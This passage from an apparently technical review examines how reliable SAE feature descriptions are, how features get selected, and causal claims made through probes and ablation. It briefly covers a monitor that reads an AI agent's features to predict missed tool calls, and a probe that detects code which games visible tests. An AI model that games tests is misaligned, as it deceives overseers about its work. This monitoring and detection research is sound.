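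The values near zero for simulation and purity probably exaggerate the problem. The average simulation score over the Pythia features was 0.52 in one draw and −0.12 in another. An average over about 240 features should hardly move if each feature gets its own random passages. The averages of the five draws also fall in the same order, at similar values, for Apertus-8B. Something else probably differed between the draws, perhaps because the software chose the same positions in the ranking of top passages for every feature. Average detection scores stayed between 0.61 and 0.63, so the detection figure of 0.18 does not exaggerate the problem in this way. It is low partly because each detection score is based on only about twenty passages, so one changed answer moves the score by 0.05, about as much as features typically differ from one another.

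The lists of best-scoring features were even less stable. Two random lists of ten, chosen from 240 features, share 0.4 features on average. Converted to the same scale, van der Ben and colleagues' results for Pythia show that the lists from two draws shared about 0.3 features when ranked by simulation, 0.7 by purity, 0.9 by detection and 2.3 by fuzzing. When only the wording changed, about nine of the ten best features by detection stayed on the list. On Apertus-8B, the overlap between draws was at chance level for both simulation and detection. Ties probably contribute to this, since detection scores move in steps of 0.05 and many features must therefore have the same score.

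A feature's description can change with the collection of text used to produce it. One Apertus feature got four descriptions from four collections: headings and titles, physical properties of objects, the attribution of statements, and assembly language code. Their simulation scores were all between 0.68 and 0.82. An author who wanted to present the feature as a detector of attributed statements could cite the highest score of the four. Some features behave differently in different kinds of text, so not all of this variation is noise. But scores also differed between two general collections of web text, where specialisation is a less likely explanation.

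van der Ben and colleagues also compared three SAE designs. In seven of the eight combinations of model and score, the choice of design accounted for at most 3% of the variance they analysed, and in the eighth, detection on Apertus-8B, for 15%. The four pipeline choices together accounted for nearly all the rest. They tested only one version of each design on each model, and adding up four sources of variation favours the pipeline. Still, if two papers report different average scores, the difference may come from their passages and not from their SAEs.

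### What happens to a high score on a second try

When reliability is low, the best score in a group usually falls if someone repeats the test. This is regression to the mean. If $\mu$ is the average score and $x$ the score of one feature, the expected score on a new draw is approximately

$$\mu + \text{ICC}\,(x - \mu).$$

If the average detection score is 0.67 and the reliability is 0.178, a feature that scored 0.95 should score about 0.67 + 0.178 × 0.28 = 0.72 on a new draw. The 0.67 is typical of the experiment with different collections of text. The average in the experiment that produced the reliability figure was 0.62, which gives an expected score of 0.68. With either average, the feature is expected to lose most of its lead over the average. The formula describes an average over many such features, so a particular one may keep its high score.

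The remedy is to score each feature several times. If the errors are independent, the reliability of an average over $k$ draws is

$$\frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r},$$

where $r$ is the reliability of one draw. With $r = 0.178$, five draws are enough to reach 0.5, and fourteen to reach 0.75. More passages per draw would help in the same way. Paulo and colleagues' 200 passages per feature should give a much steadier detection score than twenty.

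An explanation also depends on all its descriptions being right. If each of ten descriptions has an 80% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all ten are right is $0.8^{10}$, about 11%, and on average two are wrong. For an even chance that all ten are right, each would need about a 93% chance. Errors may cluster because one explainer wrote all the descriptions, and that would make a fully correct list somewhat more likely. Still, if a published list has no doubtful descriptions, someone may have removed them.

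### Inspecting the most predictive features

For each of their 113 classification tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues built a separate classifier from each of the 128 features selected for that task. They then had GPT-4o describe the feature whose classifier scored highest, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Some descriptions fitted the task. The best feature for recognising basketball players, with a score of 0.94, had a description about basketball teams, players and terms. The best feature for telling male from female historical figures responded to references to women, so its description makes sense if the reader knows that the feature counts against "male".

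Other descriptions were almost certainly wrong. One feature scored 0.99 on a task about Italy but was described as "names of researchers and scientific authors". A feature that responded to those names would be unlikely to score so well, and Kantamneni and colleagues conclude that this one really responds to Italian concepts. An author who dropped the feature because of its odd description would be hiding a good reason for the classifier's verdicts.

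In a third group, the feature seemed to have little to do with the task. One feature separated human text from text written by ChatGPT with a score of 0.82. Its description mentioned statistical and numerical data, but it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. Kantamneni and colleagues checked the dataset and found that the machine-written texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. Another feature, described as responding to mathematical or programming notation, was the best one for recognising short texts and three categories of news, with scores of at least 0.98 on all four tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues attribute these results to the length of the texts.

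These examples come from a table of features that the researchers found interesting. The table shows that all three kinds of feature occur among the most predictive ones, but not how often, because the researchers give no counts. They do say that most of the descriptions were either relevant to the task or visibly spurious.

Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether a language model could recognise the useful features from their descriptions. For the "living room" task, they asked OpenAI's o1 model to rank eight features by how relevant their descriptions were and to put spurious ones lower. It ranked a feature for laboratory equipment last. On the French test sentences, that feature scored 0.648, the highest of the eight, while the feature for living rooms scored 0.640. The difference is tiny, and the ranking was roughly right for the other features. The researchers suggest that the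 description may be poor or that the test sentences may contain an accidental cue. In either case, leaving out the feature because of its description would have removed the evidence of a problem.

### Whether important features are harder to describe

Leaving out puzzling features may mean leaving out important ones. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in most of the models they tested, the features that seemed most important were harder to describe than random ones. They judged importance by setting each feature to zero in the SAE's reconstruction and measuring how much worse the language model became at predicting the next token. In eight models, they compared the 100 features whose removal did the most damage with 100 random ones. One language model described each feature and another used the description to predict which passages activate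 it, and then the two swapped roles. The table shows the results for six of the models, and again 0.5 is chance.

| Model | Most damaging features, Qwen explains | Random features, Qwen explains | Most damaging features, Mistral explains | Random features, Mistral explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
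| Gemma-2-9B | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

Two smaller Pythia models followed the same pattern as the large one. With Qwen as the explainer, descriptions of GPT-2's most damaging features were no better than guessing. The gap between the most damaging features and the random ones was small in the Gemma models, and in Llama the most damaging features had slightly better descriptions.

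Delisle and Tan trace the gap to massive activations, a few extremely large values that many language models produce at certain tokens. Because of these values, 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the activations they studied lies along a single direction. An SAE can reconstruct that direction from dozens of features that each point partly along it, with their other components cancelling out. Removing one of these features upsets the cancellation and does a lot of damage, even if the feature corresponds to no concept. In GPT-2, on average 47 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage had no counterpart in a second training run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random.

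They found two remedies. One is to train the SAE on activations without the dominant direction and add that direction back afterwards. In the five models with the largest gaps, the most damaging features then scored between 0.72 and 0.76 with Qwen as the explainer, close to the scores of random features. The other is to keep the SAE but exclude from the ranking any feature that points noticeably along the dominant direction, which removes less than 4% of the features. This filter is fixed in advance because it depends on a feature's direction, not on whether its description makes sense.

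As in Gerasimov and colleagues' tests, the damage here is to next-token prediction, not to a classifier. When Delisle and Tan trained classifiers on 20 features for four tasks, using SAEs trained without the dominant direction changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point in every model. The results matter more for researchers who explain a language model's own decisions and rank its features by damage. If they dropped the features with meaningless descriptions, they could lose many of their highest-ranked features.

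### Descriptions as hypotheses

A reasonable defence of picking the most promising features is that a description can be a hypothesis to test. Peng and colleagues recommend SAEs for finding unknown concepts. They argue that Kantamneni and colleagues' poor results don't count against this use, because each of the 113 tasks in that study began with a known concept.

Their main example is hypothesis generation, from work by Movva and colleagues. A researcher might ask which concepts predict engagement with news headlines or partisanship in speeches to the US Congress. SAE features supply candidates, such as "protests or actions of dissent" for headlines and, for speeches, criticism of Congress for inaction. The concept need not be new, since a researcher may know what surprise is without knowing that it predicts how many people click on a headline.

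Choosing the best candidates does no harm if the researcher then tests them on held-out data, meaning texts that played no part in the choice. A person or a language model marks the new texts that fit the description, without seeing the feature's activations, and the researcher checks whether the marks predict the outcome. A candidate that looked good by luck will usually fail this test, however many others the researcher rejected first. But the more candidates the researcher tests this way, the more likely it is that at least one will pass by luck. If a researcher tests twenty candidates with no real effect, each at the usual 5% level, about one will pass. Dividing the level by twenty, to 0.25%, keeps the chance of even one false success below 5%.

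Held-out texts from the same source do not expose every mistake. In the dataset of human and ChatGPT texts, the hypothesis that machine-written text ends in a full stop would probably pass a test on held-out texts, because they would have the same quirk. Only texts from other sources could show that the rule does not hold generally. The test also measures what predicts the outcome, which may differ from what the classifier uses. To explain a classifier, the researcher would at least have to predict the classifier's own scores, and even that would show only a correlation.

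### What an honest report would list

Readers can judge a selection of features if the authors provide:

- the rule they used to select the features, and whether they fixed it before reading the descriptions;
- the number of features, explainers, layers and SAEs they examined, and how they chose among them;
- the features that met the rule but have poor descriptions, in their proper places in the ranking and with their contributions;
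- a random sample of the classifier's other features, with every description as the explainer wrote it.

van der Ben and colleagues add a checklist for the scores. It asks for the collection of text, the number of activating passages and how the authors selected them, the number of independent draws, the explainer's name and version, and at least one measure of stability. They suggest treating results with caution if the intraclass correlation is below 0.5, or if lists of top features from two draws overlap less than twice as much as chance would produce.

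The random sample should come from the features that the classifier actually uses, since most of an SAE's features may have no weight in the classifier. It also needs to be fairly large. If twelve randomly chosen descriptions are all correct, the true error rate could still be as high as 22%, at the 95% confidence level. If sixty are all correct, that upper limit falls to about 5%.

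## What it means for a classifier to rely on a feature

Authors can describe features accurately and choose them fairly, and the classifier may still not depend on them. Premise 3 is that it does. But "the classifier uses this feature" can mean four different things, listed here from weakest to strongest:

- Decodability: a probe can predict the class, or some concept, from the feature's activation.
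- Weight: the fitted classifier multiplies the feature by a number other than zero.
- Influence: on real inputs, the classifier's output changes if the feature changes and everything else stays fixed.
- Use by the network: the language model that produced the activations depends on the feature in its own behaviour, such as the answers it gives.

Premise 3 requires that the feature influence the classifier's decisions, whereas a claim about how a language model itself makes decisions requires that the network use the feature. How hard each claim is to check depends on the set-up.

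| Claim | Classifier trained on features | SAE trained on an existing classifier | Language model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decodability | Test a probe on new texts | Test a probe on new texts | Test a probe on new texts |
| Weight | Look it up | Calculate it for a linear probe; a deeper network has no single weight per feature | No single weight per feature |
| Influence | Calculate it | Calculate it for a linear probe, apart from the reconstruction error; for a deeper network, change the feature and rerun the later layers | Change the feature and rerun the later layers |
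| Use by the network | Experiment on the language model | For a linear probe, experiment on the language model; for a deeper network, same as influence | Same as influence |

When the whole network is the classifier, a feature's influence on the output is the same thing as the network's use of that feature. But when someone trains a small classifier on a language model's features, a feature can influence the small classifier's output without the language model using it, because the language model never receives that output.

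### Information that a probe can decode

An accurate probe shows at most that the activations contain the information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that later layers may never use the property that a probe decodes, and that a flexible enough probe can reach high accuracy by fitting noise. A probe can also memorise which words go with which class. Researchers check for this with control tasks, which give each word a random label (*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, 2026). If a probe learns the random labels about as well as the real ones, its accuracy is little evidence that the activations represent the concept.

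Passing this control doesn't show that the network uses the information. To test whether it does, Elazar and colleagues used a probe to find the direction of a property, removed that direction from the activations, and measured how much the model's performance changed.

Two models can give similar probe results but respond very differently to interventions. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compares Chameleon-7B and BAGEL, two models that handle both images and text. At one layer of each model, a probe could decode the target information from a single direction, perfectly in Chameleon-7B and with a score of 0.73, still well above chance, in BAGEL. Changing that direction had a clear, selective effect of 33 percentage points in Chameleon-7B. In BAGEL, neither changing that direction nor changing 16 directions at once had a significant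 selective effect.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports more generally that, in two families of language models, the parts that encode a concept did not causally overlap with the parts that generate the output. This can't hold for every concept, because removing a probe's direction sometimes changes a model's answers, as in the truth-probe experiment below.

### Weights that the data do not determine

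The weights of a fitted classifier are a matter of record, but a different set of weights might have done just as well. Suppose feature A has the description "expressions of doubt" and feature B "the word 'perhaps'", and that in the training documents the two always fire together and equally strongly. If their common activation is $a$, their joint contribution is

$$w_A a + w_B a = (w_A + w_B)\,a,$$

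so only the sum of the weights affects the predictions. Suppose the best sum is 1.5. Many classifiers are trained with an L1 penalty, which is proportional to $|w_A| + |w_B|$ and equals 1.5 times a constant for every non-negative split. The training data and the penalty therefore give no reason to prefer one split to another.

The table adds a third feature, C, with a weight of 1.0, and assumes that all three fire with an activation of 1.

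| Weight of A | Weight of B | Sum of weights | Sum of squared weights | Top of the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.25 | A, "expressions of doubt" |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.125 | C |
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 | B, "the word 'perhaps'" |

Three classifiers with identical predictions on these documents therefore have three different explanations. Setting A to zero changes the score by 1.5 in the first, by 0.75 in the second and not at all in the third. Each result is true of its classifier, but chance determined which of the three the researcher ended up with.

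*The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (2012), which studies linear regression with the L1 penalty, gives an example with five observations and ten variables in which two algorithms found different solutions. It also proves that the solution is unique with probability one if the variables come from a continuous distribution. That result doesn't cover features recorded only as present or absent, as in Gallifant and colleagues' preferred version, and two rare features can easily have the same values in every training document. In lecture notes on high-dimensional data, Breheny writes that one common fitting algorithm gives different answers depending on the order of the variables. The description at the top of the list could then depend on how the SAE happens to number its features.

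A penalty on the squared weights removes the ambiguity because it is smallest when the weight is split equally between A and B. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, combine it with the L1 penalty, so that strongly correlated variables tend to enter or leave the model together. This makes the list repeatable, but it also ranks C above both A and B, even though A and B together contribute more than C.

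Exact duplicates of features are probably rare, but near-duplicates are enough to make the weights unstable. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) give an example from a logistic-regression probe that detects whether a statement is true. They varied the strength of the penalty and compared the 30 features with the largest weights to the top 30 without a penalty. About 23 of the 30 were the same with a weak penalty, 18 with a stronger one and only 4 with the strongest (counts converted from the paper's overlap measure). The probe's accuracy on its training data stayed between 98% and 100% throughout. They left this probe out of their main experiments because "the features the probe relies on" had no definite meaning until someone picked a penalty.

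*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that if two equally good models rank a pair of correlated features in opposite orders, no importance ranking can be complete, stable and faithful to both models. A complete ranking has to put one feature above the other, and a stable ranking has to give the same order for both models, so a ranking that does both must be wrong about one of them. In the paper's survey of 77 public datasets, importance rankings were unstable under retraining in 68%.

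The theorem doesn't rule out explaining one particular classifier. If a company uses the first classifier in the table, its score depends on A and not on B, and someone it has rejected needs to know that. But the company can't conclude that, in general, expressions of doubt matter more than the word "perhaps", since a retrained classifier might reverse the order.

Caraker and colleagues suggest averaging over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) instead studies all models whose expected loss is at most slightly above that of a reference model. Across these models, A's weight ranges from 0 to 1.5. A simpler remedy for a short list is to group features that nearly always fire together and report their joint contribution, which is 1.5 in every row of the table.

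### Influence on actual inputs

Influence is easy to calculate for a linear classifier on features. If feature $i$ changes from $a_i$ to $a_i'$ and the others stay fixed, the score changes by exactly $w_i(a_i' - a_i)$. The only choice is the replacement value $a_i'$. In the invented sports classifier, setting the match-statistics feature to zero lowered the score of the article about a club's accounts by 2.4. If the feature's average activation over all articles is 0.5, setting it to that average lowers the score by 1.8. The original score was 1.0, so the label changes to business either way.

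A feature with a large weight has no influence if it never fires on the inputs, as with the Olympic events feature in that example. A feature can also influence the score without changing the label. If the original score had been 4, the label would still have been sports after removing the match-statistics feature. A claim of influence should therefore specify the inputs, the comparison and whether the output is a score or a label.

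Researchers often measure a feature's influence by how much accuracy falls when they scramble it. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) defines a model's reliance on a feature as the change in the model's loss when a new random draw replaces the feature's value. This measure can miss harmful features. Suppose a feature wrongly pushes many human reviews toward "machine". Scrambling it may lower the loss, so the model's reliance on it would be negative even though the feature decides many verdicts. An author whose review the detector has rejected needs to know how far the feature moves the output, whether or not that makes the classifier more accurate.

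For a linear probe that existed before the SAE, the same arithmetic works except for the part of the activation vector that the SAE failed to reconstruct, which can account for most of the score. Tiwari and colleagues examined a probe on the language model Qwen3-8B that detects code written to pass the visible tests without solving the problem. They found that 74% of the probe's margin came from the part the SAE failed to reconstruct. Removing 50 selected features changed 33% of the probe's predictions when the probe received the reconstruction, but only 2% when it received the real activations. Descriptions of those 50 features would therefore explain how the probe classifies reconstructions, but in practice the probe is used on real activations.

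### A truth probe and the model's answers

In their main experiment, Tiwari and colleagues tested whether the language model also uses the features that a probe relies on. They gave the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B factual statements, told it to respond incorrectly, and had it reply "True" or "False". Their probe is a direction, found with an existing method, that separates true statements from false ones almost perfectly, scoring 0.98 where guessing gives 0.5.

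One ranking of an SAE's 16,384 features ordered them by their weight in the probe. Another ordered them by the sensitivity of the model's answer to each feature, meaning how fast the difference between the scores for "True" and "False" changes when the feature's activation changes slightly. The top 16 of the two rankings had 2 features in common, and the top 200 had 22. Across all the list lengths tested, the overlap was 11–14%, far more than chance would produce but only a small part of either list.

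They then removed features from the model's activations and let it answer. Removing 16 features near the top of both rankings changed the answer for 13% of the statements, and removing 54 changed it for 27%. Removing an equal number of features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the removals had not simply broken it.

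The features that ranked high only for the probe moved the probe's score about five times as much as the shared features did. They had much less effect on the model.

The difference between 27% and 6% is the most favourable comparison. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other, the figures were 12.2% for shared features, 8.5% for probe-only features and 1.0% for random ones. Probe-only features clearly have an effect, and it may be only modestly smaller than that of shared features.

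Another comparison, with 16 features in each set, shows what goes wrong when the weight alone determines the ranking.

| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contributions to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Largest weights in the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest sensitivity of the answer | 5.4% | 0.06 |
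| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Tiwari and colleagues selected the features in the first row with a method that accounts for both each feature's weight and how strongly it fires. Removing these 16 features changed nearly as many answers as removing the probe's entire direction, which changed 18.1%. So the probe can help find features that the model uses, but sorting by weight mostly missed them. Sorting by sensitivity alone was no better, presumably because removing a feature that hardly ever fires rarely changes the answer, however sensitive the answer is to it.

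This is encouraging for lists of contributions, but it comes from a probe whose direction as a whole affects the model's answers. Better sorting wouldn't help where a direction has no effect on the model, as in BAGEL. Tiwari and colleagues also stress that they mainly tested one model, one layer and one SAE.

In a test with 800 statements, removing 16 shared "truth" features changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features seem to push the model toward answering "True" whether or not the statement is true. The model uses them, so the analogue of premise 3 holds, but "truthfulness" would be the wrong description.

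### Why observation does not fix the effect of a change

Guo, Li and Chen (2026) show in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* why it is hard to learn the effect of a feature, once it has been found, by collecting more correlations. Their proposition covers any quantity that depends only on activations and outputs for ordinary texts, such as a correlation, a difference between class averages or a probe's weight. If a researcher changes the activations in a direction in which they never vary across those texts, no such quantity can determine the size or even the sign of the effect without further assumptions about the network.

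Suppose two numbers in a network's activations, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are equal on every text, and the network's output always equals their common value. Many networks would fit these observations.

| How the network computes its output | Output when both numbers are 3 | Effect of raising only $x_1$ by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 3 | +1 |
| $x_2$ | 3 | 0 |
| $\tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2$ | 3 | +0.5 |
| $2x_2 - x_1$ | 3 | −1 |

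A probe that predicts the output from $x_1$ has a slope of 1, which implies an effect of +1 in every row. In the second row, which is Guo and colleagues' example, the true effect is zero.

The two features with a total weight of 1.5 posed a similar problem, but there the researcher could look up the weights. For a network, the closest equivalent is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each activation changes. If $H$ stands for the activations, $F(H)$ for the output and $\Delta(H)$ for the change the researcher makes, the predicted average effect is

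$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(H)^{\top}\,\nabla F(H)\right].$$

The calculation multiplies each activation's change by the output's sensitivity to that activation, adds up the products for each text, and averages the totals over texts. Anyone with access to the network can calculate this average with one backward pass per text.

The proposition doesn't rule out learning an effect by observation if the texts vary the activations in every direction. Guo and colleagues compared prompts only within groups of at most eleven, which cover at most ten directions, and nearly all of a typical change fell outside those directions. Larger samples would cover more, but a probe can still be wrong because it fits one straight line across texts. If the output is $x^3$ and the texts contain only $x = -1$ and $x = 1$, the probe's slope is 1, while the slope of $x^3$ at both points is 3.

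Guo and colleagues removed single SAE features from GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B on tasks such as recalling a country's language or doing simple arithmetic. Among removals that had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted whether the right answer would become more or less likely in 91–97% of cases, depending on the model. A linear probe did so in 17–35%.

A coin flip would score higher than 17–35%, which suggests that the comparison is unfair to the probe. The probe reads only the final position in the prompt, so it predicts no change if the feature fires only earlier, and Guo and colleagues count "no change" as a wrong answer. In a follow-up, they averaged over positions, which nearly eliminated predictions of no change. This narrowed the gap, but the averaged probes still had the opposite sign to the gradient's prediction in 16–54% of cases and typically overstated its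 size by a factor of about 3 to 18.

An example from Guo and colleagues shows how such a gap can affect a list of features. Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" with probability 0.349. A statistical method selected 39 features as important for this task. Removing the top-ranked feature raised the probability only to 0.353, but removing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, and the gradient predicted both changes closely. They chose this example afterwards, using a rule that required gradient-based selection to have done better, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

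Guo and colleagues' gradient predictions did much better than Tiwari and colleagues' ranking by sensitivity. The two results are compatible because Guo and colleagues multiply the sensitivity by how much the activation actually changes, while the ranking uses sensitivity alone. Gradients also become unreliable for large changes. When Guo and colleagues pushed activations by five times a feature's maximum, the prediction was off by more than half its size for most of the features their statistical method had selected. Using a gradient to choose which features to test takes little compute, but testing them still requires changing each feature and rerunning the network.

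### Claims about a monitor and claims about an agent

Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, show how to word a claim about a feature's influence carefully. They study AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in many steps and can call tools, for example to download market data. Before each step, their monitor reads the agent's SAE features and predicts whether the step requires a tool. It is right 75% of the time when the agent is GPT-OSS 20B and 71% when it is Gemma 3 27B.

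Several of the monitor's strongest features have descriptions about numbers, and two mention punctuation. These descriptions suggest, but don't show, that the agent calls a tool when it notices numbers. To test how much the monitor relies on its features, Tatsat and Shater set some of them to zero and ran it again. For GPT-OSS, removing the top 10 features changed the prediction on 4 of 10 steps. For Gemma, removing 200 features changed it on only 1 of 10.

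They call this "evidence about the monitoring mechanism" and say explicitly that it doesn't establish what controls the agent's tool calls. It couldn't have, because they changed only the monitor's input, so the agent's action stayed the same by design. To learn about the agent, they would have to change the features while it generates its next action, which they leave to future work. They are equally careful about the descriptions, which they treat as aids to interpretation and not as definitive names. (With only ten steps per model, the result about the monitor is itself imprecise. A rate of 4 in 10 is compatible with anything from about 12% to 74%.)

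In the paper's replay of recorded tasks, GPT-OSS failed to call a tool on 343 steps that required one. The monitor flagged about 75% of these steps as needing a tool, compared with 23% of the steps that needed no tool in the main test. The agent's activations therefore often contained information that a tool was necessary even when the agent didn't call one. The features that carry this information may have played no part in the agent's choice, or something else may have outweighed them.

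The paper once treats evidence about the monitor as evidence about the agent. The monitor's strongest features are mostly in the late layers, and Tatsat and Shater take this to suggest that the agent encodes its decision there, near the point where it commits to answering or calling a tool. The position of the monitor's features doesn't establish this.

### When correlation is enough

If a developer claims only that a monitor predicts missed tool calls, much of this discussion is irrelevant. The monitor is useful if its warnings are right, whether or not it relies on the same features as the agent, and the developer can test its predictions directly on new texts.

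For some purposes, correlation is a better guide than reliance. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and trained a model with an L1 penalty to predict it. They then ranked the genes in two ways, one giving credit only to genes that the model used and the other sharing credit among correlated genes. The second ranking found more of the 40, because the penalty had made the model pick some genes from each correlated group and ignore others that were just as informative. Someone who uses SAE features to look for new hypotheses, as Peng and colleagues recommend, similarly wants to find informative features whether or not the classifier uses them.

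The same sharing of credit is misleading when the goal is to explain the model itself. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict deaths from four variables, including age and waist circumference, and left out body mass index. The correlation-based method still gave body mass index some of the credit, although changing it could not have changed any prediction.

They also trained a classifier to predict which borrowers would default on a loan. For each applicant, they replaced the values of up to ten features with the features' averages, in order of importance. The predicted risk fell much faster when the order came from the method that credits only the features the model uses. A rejected applicant who wants to know what to change needs that order, because changing a feature is an intervention.

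*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recounts a serious objection to explanations of this kind, that changing one feature while holding correlated ones fixed evaluates the model on inputs that never occur. In the example with twin features, no document activates "expressions of doubt" without also activating "the word 'perhaps'". For such pairs, it makes more sense to change both features together, or to rewrite the text and let all the features change. The objection is a reason to choose a realistic change, but correlation still can't replace the experiment.

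A claim about prediction is also limited, because a correlation may not hold in other data. Tatsat and Shater tested their monitor on a different benchmark without retraining it. Its predictions of whether a step required a tool held up well, agreeing with the benchmark in about 88% of cases for GPT-OSS and 78% for Gemma. The accuracy of a second monitor, which predicts how risky the next tool call is, fell from about 90% to less than 50% for both models. Tatsat and Shater assigned risk levels to the new tools only roughly, which may explain part of the drop. The second monitor's strongest features for Gemma concern passwords and accounts, which may well signal risk in one set of tools but not in another.

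## Ablation and other interventions

In a deeper network, researchers test a feature's influence by changing it and rerunning the later layers. The most common change is ablation, which sets the feature to zero or to its average.

### Removing a feature step by step

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed features from Gemma 2 2B like this:

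1. Run the model up to the SAE's layer and record the activation vector $\mathbf{x}$.
2. Encode $\mathbf{x}$ into features, decode them into the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, and keep the error $\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}$.
3. Set feature $i$ to zero and decode again.
4. Add the error back and put the result in place of $\mathbf{x}$.
5. Run the remaining layers and compare the output with the original one.

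Steps 2 to 4 amount to subtracting the feature's activation times its direction:

$$(\hat{\mathbf{x}} - z_i\mathbf{d}_i) + (\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}) = \mathbf{x} - z_i\mathbf{d}_i$$

Without step 4, the change in output would combine the effect of removing the feature with the effect of everything the SAE failed to reconstruct. An alternative is to run the later layers on the reconstruction twice, once with the feature and once without it. This also isolates the feature's effect, but in a network that runs on reconstructions. Such a network can behave very differently from the original, as Tiwari and colleagues' code probe did.

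Finally, an ablation experiment needs a control. In one of Hoang and colleagues' tasks, the prompt assigns labels to certain trigger words, and the model has to give the right label for a new list of words. Removing nine features that are active on nearly all such prompts cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. The researchers also removed 20 other sets of nine features, chosen to fire about as often and as strongly, and accuracy averaged 93.6%, so the original nine clearly matter. In the weakest of the 12 comparisons, accuracy was 95.7% after removing the selected features and 98.3% after removing matched ones, so any similar removal would have caused more than a third of the drop.

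Matching the control feature matters because most features are inactive on any given token, and removing an inactive feature does nothing. Almost any active feature would look important compared with an inactive one. Liu and Deng (2026) avoid this problem in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* by pairing each feature with one of matched size that is active at the same position.

### Zero, average and other replacement values

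*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for an activation. A neuron whose activation is always between 4 and 6, for example, is never at zero. Mean ablation instead replaces the activation with its average over some reference texts. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found zero ablation too aggressive when cutting a model down to the parts needed for one task, because the model then needed many more parts to keep working.

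The choice between zero and mean ablation usually matters less for SAE features. A feature that fires at strength 10 on 1% of tokens has an average of 0.1, so the two are nearly the same. But if it fires at that strength on 60% of tokens, its average is 6, so on a token where it fires, zero ablation removes 10 and mean ablation removes only 4.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all replacement values on one scale. They pair each true statement with a false one that differs only in the fact asserted. If a neuron's activation is $a$ on a statement and $a'$ on its partner, replacing it with $v$ corresponds to a dose of

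$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}.$$

Suppose the neuron has an activation of 6 on the true statement, 2 on the false one and 3 on average over all texts.

| Replacement | Value | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | +1 |
| Midpoint of the pair | 4 | 0 |
| Average over all texts | 3 | −0.5 |
| Value on the false partner | 2 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −2 |

Only the midpoint between the neuron's values on the true and false statements removes the distinction between them. Setting the neuron to zero moves it well past its value on the false statement, so a large effect from zero ablation may come from the false signal this inserts. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) calls this "spoofing" and tries to minimise it by replacing the neuron's value with the constant that harms the model's performance least.

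### One feature or several, one position or all

Ablating one feature at a time can miss features that can substitute for each other. Suppose a network's output is the larger of two features' activations, and both are 1. Removing either one leaves the output at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0. A researcher who tested them separately would conclude that neither matters. This can't happen to the score of a linear classifier, where the effect of removing several features is the sum of their separate effects. In a deeper network, nobody can test every combination of thousands of features, so the obvious candidates for joint removal are those that fire together or have similar descriptions.

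The effect of an ablation also depends on the token positions where the feature is removed. Hoang and colleagues removed features only at the last token of the prompt. If the same feature was active on earlier tokens, later layers could still use it from there. Removing it at every token tests the feature as a whole but disturbs the model more.

Ablation results also depend on the SAE used. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained five SAEs from different random seeds in each of three settings on image-processing networks. Li matched features across SAEs by direction, removed a feature and its match separately, and compared the resulting changes in the network's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the change from removing the original feature. Depending on the setting, 12% to 70% of pairs passed,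 compared with none when the second SAE had random directions. An auditor using a different SAE may therefore be unable to reproduce an ablation result, even with the most similar feature available.

### How ablation can understate a feature's importance

Backup can also come from later layers. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when one layer of a language model's attention heads was removed, a later layer seemed to take over the function of those heads, which move information between tokens. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found such self-repair in several models, though it was incomplete and noisy.

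Ahmad and colleagues argue that the later parts do not take over anything. They were pulling against the earlier signal all along, and when it disappears, so does their opposition. In tests on four language models that judged statements true or false, they changed the one or two neurons that carried most of the verdict, and measured the contribution $E$ of each later neuron or direction at several doses. For 68 of 81, it followed a sloping line,

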